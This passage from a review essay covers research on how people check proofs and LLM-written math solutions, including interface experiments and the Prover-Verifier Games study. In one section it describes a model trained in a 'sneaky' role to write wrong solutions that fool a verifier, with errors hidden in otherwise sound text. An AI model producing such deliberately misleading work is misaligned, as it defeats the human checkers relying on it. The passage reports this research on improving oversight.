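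Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, had 94 mathematicians judge five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% accepted two typical textbook proofs and rejected an argument based only on examples, while 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a purely visual one. Because the typical proofs were sound, agreement on them is little evidence of how often mathematicians catch a subtle error.

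*Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) compared undergraduates who studied a proof with audio commentary and animations pointing out its logical links with others who studied an ordinary written proof. Both groups did about equally well on a test straight afterwards, but the group with the commentary remembered less later. Pointing out the links may have left those students with less to work out for themselves.

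People seem to read a proof in much the same way whether they are trying to understand it or check it. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences in eye movements between the two tasks. This makes the result about commentary somewhat more relevant to graders, although similar eye movements don't imply similar success at finding errors.

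### Experiments with word problems

Two controlled experiments tested how the presentation of a model's solution affects the people checking it. Both used grade-school word problems instead of proofs.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, recruited 129 undergraduates and analysed the results of 125. They randomly assigned each student to one of four ways of presenting solutions to GSM8K problems:

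- plain text, in paragraphs that follow the solution step by step;
- highlighted steps, which the student reveals one at a time;
- lines of simplified computer code, with a panel that tracks the variables;
- a graph, in which arrows connect each value to the values calculated from it.

The three interactive versions also kept the problem on screen beside the solution, summarised its key facts and gave each variable its own colour. Each student judged ten solutions and had to name the wrong step in any solution they rejected.

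| Presentation | Right verdicts | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive versions beat plain text on both measures of accuracy, and the differences were statistically significant. The three did not differ significantly from one another in verdicts, and no two versions differed significantly in time.

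The students' verdicts are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, more than any group did. Each student saw only one sound solution, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often students accept sound solutions. The share of wrong steps identified is better evidence, because a student can't score well on it just by rejecting every solution. On that measure, students with the graph scored 19 percentage points higher than those with plain text.

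The graph is the closest of the four to a proof with cited premises, because its arrows show what each value depends on. But the experiment can't show that the arrows caused the improvement, since the summary, the colours and the layout changed too. The errors were also planted, and planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones, at least for models. Every group gave one verdict per solution, so the experiment tested how to display steps, not whether people should mark each one.

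In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that when they trained a model only to get right answers, it became more accurate, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

To prevent this, the researchers trained the model over several rounds alongside a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The larger model then earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with right solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, a new verifier learned from these solutions as well.

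In the main test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with right and wrong solutions in equal numbers. The researchers left out four people who did no better than chance. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the solutions the model wrote before training, and more of them were right. However, the model solved fewer problems than the version trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

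The experiment did not require numbered steps or citations, so it is evidence for clear writing in general. Its time limit also makes it a poor guide to grading olympiad proofs, which can take hours. In a smaller pilot with ten people, sneaky solutions from later rounds were harder to recognise as wrong, because most of the text was sound and the mistake was in one place. Everyone saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness may explain part of the added difficulty.

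### What marking steps may cost

In Hard2Verify, marking every step took about two and a half hours per solution, including reviews. Graders who only need to know whether the proof is valid can save some of this time by stopping at the first invalid step, as PRM800K's labellers did.

Numbered steps also make a proof longer. Lamport's first structured version of Spivak's proof took up about 40% more space, mostly because it gave reasons that Spivak had left out. One referee of a paper with very detailed structured proofs called the style "very tedious" and complained that it did not separate routine manipulations from surprising ones. Another referee, whose job was to check the proofs, found the structure very helpful when reading the proofs from the top level down. This matches Lamport's impression in 1993 that readers looking for errors liked structured proofs much more than readers who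 wanted to skim did.

A grader who concentrates on single steps can lose sight of the whole argument. Lamport had this problem when writing proofs. In a note on *How to Write a Proof*, he recalls that an earlier method left him "lost in a maze of details", unable to keep track of what he had proved. He solved this by grouping the steps into levels, and he recommends about four to ten steps per level.

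Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine mathematicians and describe two strategies besides reading line by line: trusting colleagues who have already read the proof, and reading it in larger modules to see how these fit together. In Weber's earlier study, seven of the eight mathematicians worked out what kind of proof they were reading and what it assumed before they checked the lines. One rejected an argument as soon as he saw that it assumed its own conclusion. A grader who started with the individual steps might take longer to notice this, or fail to notice that the proof omits a case.

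A neat layout can also mislead people. Weber describes a 1989 study by Martin and Harel in which future primary-school teachers accepted flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format of statements and reasons, but rejected valid proofs written in paragraphs. Experienced graders may be less easily swayed, but numbered steps look much like the two-column format.

It therefore seems sensible for graders to read the claim and the top-level steps first, then mark the individual steps, and finally judge separately whether the steps prove the claim. Nobody has tested this order against the alternatives.

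It takes less work to point graders only to the doubtful places than to mark every step. Partway through the work on the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving the judges a summary of possible gaps in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which they had instructed not to give a verdict. The judges said this made them faster and better at finding errors. They agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts about as often as before, so the summaries do not seem to have biased them towards those verdicts. But the researchers did not measure whether the judges caught more errors with the summaries.
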